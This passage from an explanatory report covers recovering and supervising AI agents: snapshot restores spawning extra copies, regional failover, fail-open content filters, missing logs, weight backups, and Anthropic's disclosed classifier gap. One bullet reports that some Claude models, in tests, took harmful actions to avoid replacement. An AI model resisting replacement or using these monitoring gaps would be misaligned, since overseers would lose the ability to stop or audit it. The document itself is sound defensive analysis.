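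None of them undoes what the agent did outside the system, such as making a payment or sending an email. The restored agent may have no record of these actions.

E2B, which rents isolated cloud machines for agents to work in, carries the greatest risk of extra instances. It pauses a machine briefly to take a snapshot, then lets it continue. A customer restores the snapshot by starting a new machine from it, which doesn't stop the original and can be repeated any number of times. If the agent's own program runs inside the machine, every restore creates another copy of the agent, with whatever keys were in memory when the snapshot was taken. E2B keeps snapshots until somebody deletes them, so a customer could start a copy long after retiring the agent.

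A restore can also fail to remove recent material. Servers that run language models often cache calculations from earlier text to avoid repeating them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the operator abandoned part of a session but the server kept its cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover cache changed a protected decision, although the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services that keep a session's cache after such a rollback.

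They recommend storing active approvals and the audit log separately from the agent's other data, where the agent cannot modify them, which is similar to Garfinkel and Rosenblum's proposal for virtual machines. If a supervisor withdrew an approval at noon and the agent was later rolled back to 11:00, the withdrawal would stay in force, and the log would still show what the agent had done since 11:00.

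*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system meant to help agents recover during long tasks. It restores an agent's context and working environment together to a checkpoint, but lets the agent keep information from attempts made after that checkpoint. The same method could carry a supervisor's later instructions into a restored copy, if the system saved them as carefully as it saves lessons from failed attempts.

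### The restart test in LEDGER

A checkpoint is useful only if the agent's memory survives the restore intact. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested this for a memory system of the same name, in which a language model extracts facts from conversations and fixed rules decide which are current. They simulated 540 days of work on software projects, with changing facts and requests to forget some of them. At each of eight checkpoints, they saved the memory to disk, loaded it into a fresh instance and continued. They did this for three configurations of LEDGER and two simpler systems that used the conversation history itself.

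All five gave the same evidence and the same verdict on each of the 1,379 test questions as they did in a run without restarts. Loading took at most 63 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a planned restart need not change what an agent remembers. The simpler systems did equally well, so the result doesn't support LEDGER's rules in particular.

Recovery after a disaster is harder than this test. Islam and colleagues restarted the systems only between checkpoints and did not test a crash while the memory was being saved. They also always loaded the snapshot they had just taken. An operator may have to use one from days earlier, and even an accurate restore would then bring back old facts.

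Deletion is the clearest example. When a user asks LEDGER to forget something, it erases the value and keeps a marker showing that it deleted a fact. Islam and colleagues warn that deleting a fact does not remove it from earlier snapshots. LEDGER stores the markers in the same file as the memories, so a snapshot from before the request would contain the fact but not the marker. A company that restored that snapshot would need a separate list of deletion requests and would have to reapply them before the agent resumed work.

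Islam and colleagues also switched the language model halfway through, from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1, and kept the stored memory. Accuracy in the second half was 95.4%, compared with 92.0% when the smaller model ran throughout and 95.7% when the larger one did. So memory and model can come from different dates and still work together, at least in this upgrade. That helps with recovery, but a restored agent that answers questions well may still be running a model its operator did not intend.

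### Pinned models and cancelled moves in Wactorz

Operators can pin a model's version, which means recording the exact version that an agent must use. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that run for months on small computers near cameras and sensors. When the system places an agent on a computer, it records the exact version and contents of each trained model the agent runs there, such as a detector, and a later restart or move uses the same files. The pinned models do not include the language model that writes the agents' code.

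Pinning prevents a recovery from changing the model by accident, but it also preserves any fault in the pinned version. If a company replaced a receipt checker because it missed forgeries but kept the old file, an agent restored with last month's pin would run the old checker again. Engineers therefore need to check a restored agent's pins against a current list of withdrawn versions.

Wactorz moves an agent between computers in a fixed order:

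1. The main computer stops the agent and sends its saved state to the destination.
2. The destination fetches any models it lacks, checks each file and starts the agent only when all of them have arrived.
3. The source keeps its copy until the destination confirms that the agent has started.
4. If no confirmation arrives, Wactorz tells the destination to drop its copy and restarts the agent where it was.

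Stopping the agent first keeps the two copies from running at the same time in a normal move. Keeping the original until the move is confirmed protects against losing the agent. If a model file fails to arrive, the destination never starts its copy, so restarting the original is safe.

A lost confirmation is harder to handle. Suppose the destination starts the agent, but the network fails before its confirmation gets through. Wactorz would order the destination to drop its copy and would restart the original. The order would go over the same broken network, and if it were lost, both copies could keep running. Kasnesis and colleagues do not explain what happens in that case. Wactorz allows agents with the same name on different computers, so the duplicate would not trigger an error, although both copies should appear on the dashboard once the network recovers. The one recorded demonstration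 did not test the cancellation step because the move succeeded.

Wactorz also saves a list of the agents it has created and restarts them all after a reboot. This is useful for a system that must survive power cuts, but it makes the list as important as the agents' own data. As with other backups, restoring an old copy of the list would presumably bring back agents retired since the copy was made, so the operator would need to compare it with a record of retirements stored elsewhere before letting any agents start.

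## Moving an AI agent service to another region

Wactorz moves an agent between computers automatically. Microsoft's Foundry still had no built-in automatic failover in mid-2026, so customers have to move their agents to another region themselves. Microsoft's recovery guidance for Agent Service covers only Standard mode, in which customers hold their agents' data in their own Azure accounts. In Basic mode, Microsoft holds the data, and customers have almost no way to recover it. The guidance also does not explain how to recover hosted agents, which became generally available in 2026, even though each hosted agent session has its own persistent file system.

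### What each side restores

An agent in Standard mode depends on several Azure services that recover in different ways. The table shows what happens if one of them fails while the rest of the region keeps working. It combines Microsoft's instructions for outages with its general guidance on Foundry.

| Part of the agent | Who restores it | Expected time | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and conversations, in the Cosmos DB database | Microsoft, if the customer turned on replication and automatic failover beforehand | 30 minutes or more once the switch begins | Up to 15 minutes of changes |
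| Uploaded files, in Azure Storage | The customer, who has to start the switch | 20 minutes or more | About 15 minutes of changes |
| Search indexes, in Azure AI Search | Microsoft, while the customer waits | Unknown | Changes under way when the service failed |
| Keys, in Key Vault | Microsoft, automatically | No figure given | No figure given |
| Monitoring, in Application Insights | The customer, who needs a separate copy in each region | No figure given | No figure given |

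The 15 minutes of lost database changes can include the deletion of an agent. Suppose a supervisor deletes an agent at 09:10 because it has been approving forged receipts. The database fails at 09:20, and the copy in the other region last received an update at 09:05. After the switch to that copy, the agent exists again, and any program that still has its identifier can use it. Microsoft warns that customers may lose deletions made just before an outage, but that a deleted agent would return is an inference. A separate list of deletions guards against the agent's return, as it does with a restored backup.

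If the whole region fails, the customer has to rebuild the agents in another, without their memory. Microsoft's estimate of almost no data loss for a Foundry system active in two regions therefore does not cover that memory, and Microsoft tells customers to plan for losing all of it.

Microsoft recommends preparing a warm standby, which for agents is a second Foundry account with a network, firewall rules and logging, but no projects, agents or models until a failover. AWS's warm standby is already running. An operator counting running agents would find none in the Microsoft standby, but would have to count again as soon as recovery started.

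### An outage in Ireland

Suppose the refund company runs its agent on Foundry in Ireland and has an empty standby account in Frankfurt. At 09:00 the agent starts a batch of 200 refunds, at four a minute. At 09:20, after 80 payments, the whole Ireland region fails. The company's response follows Microsoft's instructions. The mistakes it could make along the way are inferred, and Microsoft reports no cases of them.

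At 09:25 the company receives an alert from Azure Service Health, which reports faults in Microsoft's services. Customers can set these alerts to notify their staff or to start a script that carries out the failover. A script is faster, but it may create the Frankfurt agent before anyone has thought about the inventory. The new agent will be unlisted from the start unless the script also adds it to the registry.

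A customer may also notice a fault before any alert arrives. In January 2026, a customer posting as HAL9000 reported in *Agent Service in Sweden Central are out of service* that all their agents in that region had disappeared and that they could not create new ones. Their agents in West Europe still worked. Nothing suggests that the missing agents kept running, but a faulty list can omit a running agent, so the company should keep its own entry for the Ireland agent open until it can check whether that agent is still running.

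Staff then create new databases in Frankfurt, an identity for the agent to log in with, a project and finally the agent itself. Microsoft estimates at least 30 minutes for each project. The agent's instructions come from the company's stored files, so changes made directly on the Foundry website are missing. If a supervisor lowered the payment limit on the website last week and never updated the files, the Frankfurt agent has the old limit. Microsoft advises against such changes because they make recovery slower and less reliable.

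Staff need to check monitoring before the agent receives any work. Microsoft tells customers to turn on diagnostics, Defender and Purview in the standby account in advance. But Application Insights also has to be set up for each project, and the Frankfurt project did not exist until that morning. Microsoft mentions this in its general guidance but not in its failover steps for Agent Service. The regular checks it recommends for a standby cover models, permissions, network connections and a test run of an agent, but not whether logs arrive. If the company's project template leaves out Application Insights, the Frankfurt agent can pass all of these checks and still be partly unmonitored. Staff could give the agent a harmless test task and wait for it to appear in the logs.

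At 10:00 the company switches its customers' requests to Frankfurt. If the requests pass through a gateway, a program that forwards them to the right agent, staff only have to change the gateway. Otherwise they have to give every client program a new address and a new agent identifier. A program they miss will keep sending requests to Ireland. It will get errors until that region recovers, and then it will get answers from the old agent.

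Redirecting requests also doesn't stop agents that start on a timer. InfoQ (2026) describes Foundry "routines", then in public preview, which run agents on a schedule for jobs such as sorting support tickets overnight. If the Ireland agent has a routine, it may start work after the region recovers even though no customer is calling it.

During a complete outage, customers cannot use Foundry to change or delete the agent in Ireland. Nobody can call it either, so it is probably idle, although Microsoft does not describe what happens to a task already under way. Microsoft's failover steps do not switch off the original agents or withdraw their access, because the plan is to use them again later. When the region recovers, the agent may be able to make payments before the company can stop it, unless the company has had the payment service cancel the agent's key, as in the UAE example.

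Microsoft recommends a separate login identity for each project, so the Ireland and Frankfurt agents appear under different identities in Azure's own records. But it also recommends one Key Vault for both regions. If both agents take the payment service's key from that vault, cancelling the key to stop the Ireland agent from using the service also stops the Frankfurt agent.

### Paying each customer once

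Interrupted jobs don't move to the standby, so the company submits all 200 refunds again. The Frankfurt agent has no record of the 80 that the Ireland agent had already paid.

Without further protection, Frankfurt pays those 80 customers a second time. When Ireland recovers, its agent still has 120 refunds outstanding. If a routine or a queue in Ireland restarts the batch, the agent pays those 120 customers, whom Frankfurt has already paid. All 200 customers have then received two refunds. For an older version of Foundry, Microsoft considered interrupted jobs unlikely to resume and finish in the original region, so the 80 repeated payments from Frankfurt are more likely than the 120 from Ireland.

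A unique identifier for each task can prevent all 200 repeats:

1. When a customer's claim arrives, the company's claims system gives the refund an identifier, such as R-8841, before any agent works on it.
2. The Ireland agent sends the payment service a request to pay R-8841. The service has no record of that identifier, so it makes the payment and stores the identifier with the receipt.
3. After the failover, the Frankfurt agent asks the service to pay R-8841.
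4. The service finds the identifier, returns the original receipt and pays nothing. The Frankfurt agent marks the task as done.

In the example, Frankfurt sends 200 requests. The service pays 120 of them and answers the other 80 with old receipts. If Ireland later sends its 120 outstanding requests, it gets 120 old receipts.

Each refund's identifier has to come from the claim. Foundry gives a redeployed agent a new identifier, so a refund identifier built from the agent's name and a running number would change in the move, and the payment service would treat every repeated request as a new refund. A customer who is owed two separate refunds needs two refund identifiers, or the service will reject the second payment.

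The payment service has to look up the identifier and record it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents asking at the same moment could both find no earlier payment and both pay. The service also has to keep identifiers long enough to catch delayed repeats. Microsoft may wait three or more days before returning a Cosmos DB database to its original region. If the payment service deletes identifiers after 24 hours, it would not stop an agent that resumes old work on the third day from paying again.

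An AI agent is more likely than a conventional program to judge the same claim differently the second time. Suppose the agent in Ireland paid $40 for R-8841 and the agent in Frankfurt decides on $60. The service should refuse the new amount and alert a person. If it returned the $40 receipt instead, nobody would learn that the two agents had disagreed.

Duplicate emails are harder to prevent because a customer's mail server does not check the company's task identifiers. Comparing the text of messages would not work well, since a language model may word the same message differently each time. The company can instead make its agents send all email through one program, an outbox, which keeps a list of identifiers and sends only one message for each. This list has to survive the outage, so it can't be stored only in Ireland.

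Even an outbox can't guarantee exactly one email. If it crashes after sending a message but before recording the identifier, it will send the message again. If it records the identifier first and crashes before sending, the message never goes out. A duplicate refund notice does little harm, so the outbox should send those notices first and record them afterward. For an email that asks a supplier to ship goods, the company might prefer to record first and have someone check for unsent messages.

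### When Ireland comes back

At 15:00 the Ireland region recovers. Microsoft tells customers to wait until the region is stable before returning, so for a time the company has a complete agent in each region. Its registry lists the Frankfurt agent, but the Ireland agent is available again, with its memory as it was at 09:20. If the company cancelled the Ireland agent's payment key in the morning, it can inspect that agent safely. It can compare the agent's outstanding tasks with the payment service's records, check that logs are arriving and test the stop command, then issue a new key and send customers back.

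For failback, Microsoft instructs companies to delete the Frankfurt project, then its login identity, and then its databases if no other project uses them. Deleting the identity is a good safeguard because a forgotten copy of the agent could no longer log in to the company's Azure services. If a company redirects its customers but postpones the clean-up, the agent in Frankfurt will still have working access and will probably have lost its place in the registry.

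Deleting too early permanently erases everything the Frankfurt agent has stored since 10:00, and Microsoft cannot merge that data into the Ireland agent's memory. Before deleting anything, the company needs to copy out any instructions that supervisors gave the Frankfurt agent and any conversations that explain disputed refunds. Purview may preserve some conversations for legal requests if the company connected it beforehand, but it does not restore them to the agent.

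### Content filters during a fault

A recovered agent can be in the registry, send logs and respond to a stop command while one of its safeguards is not working. Azure's content filter screens users' prompts and the model's responses for content such as violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or does not finish in time.

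The unfiltered reply arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so software that checks only the status code will treat the reply as filtered. The fault appears only as an error message in the `content_filter_results` field, which Microsoft advises developers to check. When the error appears, the refund company could let its agent keep drafting replies but hold any payments until a filtered check succeeds. This precaution might matter more during a regional outage, when many customers move to the same standby region and the filters there have more to process.

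A missing setting would be harder to detect than a failed filter. In Foundry, customers assign a guardrail, which is a set of filtering rules, to each model deployment. The standby account in Frankfurt has no deployments before the failover, so whoever creates one there must assign the company's guardrail to it. If they forget, Azure has no fault to report, because it is applying whatever rules the new deployment has.

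Cloudflare's AI Gateway forwards requests to AI models and can have a separate model, Llama Guard 3 8B, check them for hazards. If the checking model does not respond, the customer's settings determine what happens to the request. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* says that the gateway blocks the request if any hazard category is set to "block". A preview version of the same documentation adds that the request goes ahead unchecked if a category is set to "flag". A company might choose "flag" so that staff can review doubtful messages later. After an outage of the checking model, they would find no flags for that period, as if nothing doubtful had happened.

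### Where Amazon Bedrock keeps its logs

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models from several companies, can move work between regions automatically. With its cross-Region inference option, a customer sends a request to one region, the source, and Bedrock may run the model in another. According to AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*, Bedrock chooses the destination by available capacity, speed and whether the model is working there. AWS's monitoring services, CloudWatch and CloudTrail, record the request only in the source region, so an investigator who searched the region where the model ran would find no entry.

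| Record | What it contains | On by default? | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail | Details of the call, including the region that answered it, but not the text | Yes | Source region |
| Model invocation logs | Full prompts and answers | No | Source region |
| Data AWS keeps to detect abuse | Prompts and answers, for some models | AWS decides | Destination region |

The last row is an exception to the general rule that stored data stays in the source region. It comes from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, which covers routing within one geographic area, such as the EU.

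Keeping the logs in one place makes supervision easier as long as the source region works. If that region fails, the customer has to send requests to a different one, which becomes the new source, and that region's settings determine whether the requests are logged. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that customers have to turn on invocation logging separately in each region and can store the logs only in the same region. A company that has recorded every prompt in Ireland for a year will record none in Frankfurt unless it has turned on logging there too.

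The company would still have some evidence. AWS records basic details of each call by default and keeps them available for 90 days, so investigators could establish when the agent used the model, but not what it asked or what the model answered. The same gap can arise within one region if an engineer restores the agent during an emergency by switching it to Bedrock's Responses API. AWS captures full prompts and answers only for calls to Bedrock's `bedrock-runtime` address, and the Responses API calls go to a different address.

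Worldwide routing also affects rules about where an agent's data may go. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* warns that when Bedrock checks permission for worldwide routing, it gives the region as "unspecified". A rule that forbids certain regions by name therefore doesn't stop Bedrock from processing prompts in them. A rule that permits only named regions blocks worldwide routing until the company adds "unspecified" to the list. A company that wants to keep its agents out of a region would be safer listing the regions it permits than the ones it forbids.

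### When a provider retires a model

An agent can lose its model even when every region is working, because AI companies retire old versions. The operator then has to switch to another model, much as it would switch regions, but the provider usually announces the retirement date in advance. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies how developers of open-source applications handled retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

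Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code) whose messages mentioned retired models, and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements, and 3,933 of those involved models the provider had already shut down. Automatic matching made many mistakes, so two researchers independently read a sample of 300 commits, 50 from before and 50 from after shutdown for each provider. They judged about three in five to be real moves away from a retired model. Kim used their judgements to correct the overall estimates.

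An estimated 82% of the genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, but a smaller share of the applications may have broken. The researchers classed 40% of the late migrations in the sample as repairs to a working service and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown. Developers with longer notice tended to migrate earlier. Of the migrations away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% came after shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Leaving the Assistants API also required rewriting more code, which may have led developers to plan sooner.

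In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations in the sample (8%), the application had failed silently. The model no longer answered, but the program caught the error and showed something else instead. Some programs returned an apology or an empty result, and one switched to a demonstration mode. A dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In one project, AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

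None of these 14 hidden faults is evidence of a hidden instance. They do show that a program can keep responding after its model is gone, so a monitor that checks only for a response would report the agent as healthy. The 8% figure is rough because Kim sampled equal numbers from each provider and period, regardless of how common each was, and the search could not find developers who fixed the problem without mentioning the model or who abandoned their projects.

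### Falling back to another provider

Some companies prepare for the loss of a model by using software that switches to another one automatically. In Kim's sample, only 3% of the migrations were in applications that already sent their requests through a layer able to switch between models, and 70% of those still came after the shutdown date. Among migrations that named the new model, 8% changed provider and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first.

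Microsoft recommends that its business customers switch automatically between model deployments. An application can send requests first to model capacity reserved for it, then to a pool shared across the company, and finally to a pay-as-you-go deployment. Each deployment has its own guardrail setting, so if a company configured only the first, its filtering rules could change when traffic was heavy.

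A fallback to a different provider also changes the model, which is part of the instance. An inventory that lists the refund agent with one company's model is therefore wrong as soon as another company's model takes over. Records of prompts and answers may then be in a different account and format. The new model may also decide borderline claims differently, and only 4.5% of the commits Kim matched mentioned a set of tests that could reveal such differences. Providers announce model retirements in advance, so a company has time to run old claims through the replacement and compare the decisions before the switch.

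Automatic fallback could also defeat an attempt to stop the agent, though no such case is known. Suppose the refund company's emergency procedure is to cancel the agent's key with its model provider, because an agent can't act without a model. When a supervisor cancels the key, the provider starts rejecting the agent's requests. The gateway treats any error as an outage, so it sends the requests to the second provider instead. After a few seconds, the agent resumes paying refunds, using a model that nobody is watching closely.

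Whether this happens depends on which errors trigger the fallback. The company can set the gateway to try another provider when a model is overloaded or does not respond, but to stop when a provider rejects the key. It can also put the stop control in the gateway, so that one command blocks the agent's requests to every provider. It should also cancel the agent's payment key, in case a copy of the agent is running outside the gateway.

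## Backup copies of model weights

When a provider retires a model, customers lose access, but the provider may keep the weights. Providers also keep spare copies of current weights, so that a fire or a mistaken deletion doesn't destroy the only one. A stored weights file does nothing until somebody loads it onto hardware and runs it, so it is not an instance. But anyone with a copy may be able to start an instance, so each backup is another file the provider has to guard.

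### What turns a file into an instance

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, examined how AI companies could protect their weights from theft. It concluded that someone who already has a model's weights needs only computing power and the architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into, to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

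To restore a backup in the normal way, an operator also needs permission to read the file, its decryption key and serving software that works with that model. The restored model can answer questions, but it has none of the refund agent's memory, unfinished work or payment keys, which a snapshot of the agent's machine might restore. It also has no log collector or external content filter, because those are separate programs. An employee who loads an old model onto spare machines for an experiment without adding monitoring or an inventory entry has started an unsupervised instance.

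A model can still be running after it is officially retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An inventory therefore needs to list stored weights separately from any instances running from them.

Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, which is why it cannot serve all of them indefinitely. Storing the weights costs much less. This difference helps with supervision, because somebody is likely to notice a running copy of a large model using expensive hardware, but much less likely to notice a forgotten file.

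### Reasons to keep more copies

Losing the only copy of a frontier model would be very expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To retrain the model, the company would also need the original data and methods, and it might not get exactly the same model back. South Korea's government lost the files on its G-Drive because it kept them in one building with no backup.

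Companies also need several working copies to serve their customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Each cloud presumably holds its own copy of the weights, since moving terabytes between clouds for every request would be impractical. The report also describes Claude Gov, a version that runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Anthropic does not monitor how people use it, although the government agencies may. A developer can therefore know where a copy is without seeing what its instances are doing.

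Some companies keep weights long after customers have moved on. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic does. It gave four reasons to be cautious about retiring models:

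- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular older model.
- Researchers can still learn from past models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.

Preserving the weights lets Anthropic make an old model available again, but it means the number of files to track keeps growing. The February risk report lists 19 Claude models or groups of versions. If Anthropic kept three copies of each, it would have at least 57 sets of weights to account for, not counting internal models. The commitment does not specify how many copies Anthropic will keep or where.

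Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't settle what happens to them if the company closes. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over any weights that are not yet safe to release. The new custodian would need the record of existing copies as well as the weights. Otherwise, a backup that Anthropic had left with a cloud provider might remain there without anyone knowing about it.

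### Reasons to keep fewer copies

RAND warns that a company may guard its main copy of the weights carefully and neglect the others, leaving a thief an easier target. A security team may not know about a backup, or may protect it less well. Researchers may forget to delete a temporary copy, and training can leave behind checkpoints that nobody remembers. RAND points to Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment where attackers found them.

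RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels, each intended to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The rules on copying become stricter at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The company stores weights mainly with standard cloud providers and logs who opens them |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers, never laptops; the company blocks improper copies or searches for them regularly |
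| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Weights stay in a few central locations; several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Weights stay on isolated systems; hardware limits how much data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Copies not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection |

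At level 2, staff may still make unlisted copies of the weights if the copies meet the security rules, so a company could be reasonably safe from theft and still not know how many copies it has. Level 3 is the first level that restricts which employees can make copies, and RAND suggests allowing no more than 20 people to do so.

RAND's recommendations for Level 5 conflict directly with disaster recovery. They put security well ahead of availability and rule out any alternative way to recover a lost encryption key. This closes a route that attackers could use, but if the company loses the key, it loses every copy that the key protects. A recovery team would also want emergency accounts, which particularly concerned RAND at any level because they often bypass the normal defences and can sometimes obtain every encryption key.

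The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones, and RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 in 2024. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for purpose-built sites that could run trained models at level 5 with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections and fixed software. They would probably be hard to use as emergency standbys for an ordinary data centre, because engineers could not quickly load another model or change the software.

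### Three copies

A simple calculation shows why another backup is not always an improvement. Suppose an AI company keeps three copies of a model's weights. In any year, each copy has a 1% chance of loss and a 0.5% chance of exposure to someone who should not have it. If these events are independent:

- Chance of losing all three: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.
- Chance of exposing at least one: 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

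| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance of exposing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.49% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 2.48% |

Adding a second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of exposure by about half a point. Adding a third raises the chance of exposure by almost as much again, but cuts the chance of loss by only 0.0099 points. On these figures, the third copy is worthwhile only if losing the weights would be more than about 50 times as bad as exposing them. That might hold for an old, harmless model that researchers could never reproduce. It probably doesn't hold for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the company could retrain the model if it lost the weights but couldn't undo a leak. If a company has already published the weights, exposure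 no longer matters and extra copies need only more storage.

In practice, copies rarely fail independently. Suppose all three are in one cloud region, and a tenth of each copy's 1% risk comes from disasters that would destroy the whole region. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.1%, roughly 1,000 times what it would be if they failed independently. Keeping the copies in separate zones within the region may not be enough, since two of the UAE region's three zones lost reliable power within a day in March 2026.

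Shared credentials can undo the benefit of keeping three copies, even if the copies are on different continents. For example, one administrator account might be able to read and delete all three, with an extra 0.2% chance each year that an attacker steals its password, copies the weights and deletes the originals.

- The chance of losing all three rises from one in a million to about 0.2%, or one in 500.
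- The chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 1.7%.

The shared account makes losing all three copies about 2,000 times as likely as it would be if they were independent, and it also raises the risk of exposure. The organization could require a different account to delete each copy. It should also check whether all three depend on one decryption key, since losing that key would make the copies useless even if the files were intact.

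### Recovery under tight security

In the February report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights, five of which could hinder disaster recovery. The problems in the last column of the table are inferred, and Anthropic does not report any of them.

| Control | How it protects the weights | How it could hinder recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | A large theft takes longer and is easier to detect | The weights reach the new site too slowly |
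| Limits on storage location | Nobody can write the weights outside the security perimeter | The new site is not on the permitted list |
| Approval by a second employee | An attacker needs more than one person's account | The second employee is unreachable |
| Approved network locations | A stolen login does not work from the attacker's own network | The system rejects staff working from an emergency office |
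| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | A stolen session soon expires | A login outage locks engineers out within an hour |

The bandwidth limit has the largest effect. A 1-terabyte weights file takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link. RAND's example of a strict limit, for a server on which researchers can run their own code, is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the same file would take about 285 years. Anthropic's list gives no figure for its own limit. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some found them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little against thieves and seriously hamper legitimate work.

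A company with a strict limit can place a copy at the standby site before any disaster and accept the extra exposure. Otherwise it has to lift the limit during the emergency, when staff are under pressure and attackers may be watching. It could prepare an exception in advance that names one file and one destination, requires two people's approval, and expires after a few hours, because an exception with no expiry time could remain in place long after the recovery.

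Anthropic has tightened access further since February. In August it reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. These changes make theft harder, but a script that moves a model to another site without human help needs the kind of standing access that Anthropic is trying to reduce. A company that wants both theft protection and automatic failover has to decide which recovery steps may run automatically and which must wait for a person.

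Anthropic does not claim that its published controls would stop the most capable state hackers or "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who can get even temporary access to systems that process the weights. The engineers who would restore the weights after a disaster probably belong to that group. A blog post on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the report lists the same ten controls with the caveats on six redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how completely each control works. The post also says that Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. Some of those providers will presumably need copies of the weights.

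Bandwidth limits also do not protect encryption keys. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so sending it under RAND's 400-kilobyte limit would take less than a third of a second. If a company stores encrypted backups outside its guarded network, a thief who has one of those files needs only the key to read it.

### Microsoft's missing crash dump

Such a key may have left a guarded network at Microsoft because of a crash, although it protected email accounts rather than AI systems. Storm-0558, a hacking group based in China, obtained the signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a missing check let the group read business email too.

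Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally gave this explanation:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer logins crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault.
2. The software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing error left it in. Microsoft's checks did not detect it.
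3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet.
4. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging system.

In March 2024 Microsoft corrected its account, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It said the timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure network, not whether the key was in it. Microsoft also withdrew its statement that moving the dump was consistent with standard procedure, saying only that its rules did not prohibit the move then but do now. Its leading hypothesis remained that staff mistakes let the key leave the secure network, and that the group then reached it through the engineer's account.

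The case is therefore weak evidence that a crash dump leaked the key, but it shows a risk that backup rules can miss. Engineers make crash dumps to repair a system, so they may not treat them as copies of whatever was in its memory. A dump from a server running an AI model could contain decryption keys, customers' conversations or part of the weights. A dump containing a key would be easier to overlook than one containing terabytes of weights. A company could examine its dumps inside the guarded network, delete them after the repair, and replace any key that was in memory when the system crashed.

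Microsoft also had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough. An AI company that preserves weights for decades but deletes its access logs after a year or two would likewise be unable to check whether somebody had once made a copy that is not in its inventory.

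## Monitoring gaps disclosed by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed gaps in how they monitor their own AI systems. One, like the theft of Microsoft's signing key, left no record to examine. None is known to have come from disaster recovery. But the best documented gaps began with ordinary settings, such as a label on some traffic or an old instruction to an agent, and a failover changes the same kind of settings, usually in a hurry.

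Most of the disclosures come from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, which covers events up to July 15.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers, programs that check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

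The gap occurred because the contractors' traffic carried a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking. The flag also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have detected, so Anthropic's reviewers received no alerts from these platforms. Anyone looking for a harmful conversation would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

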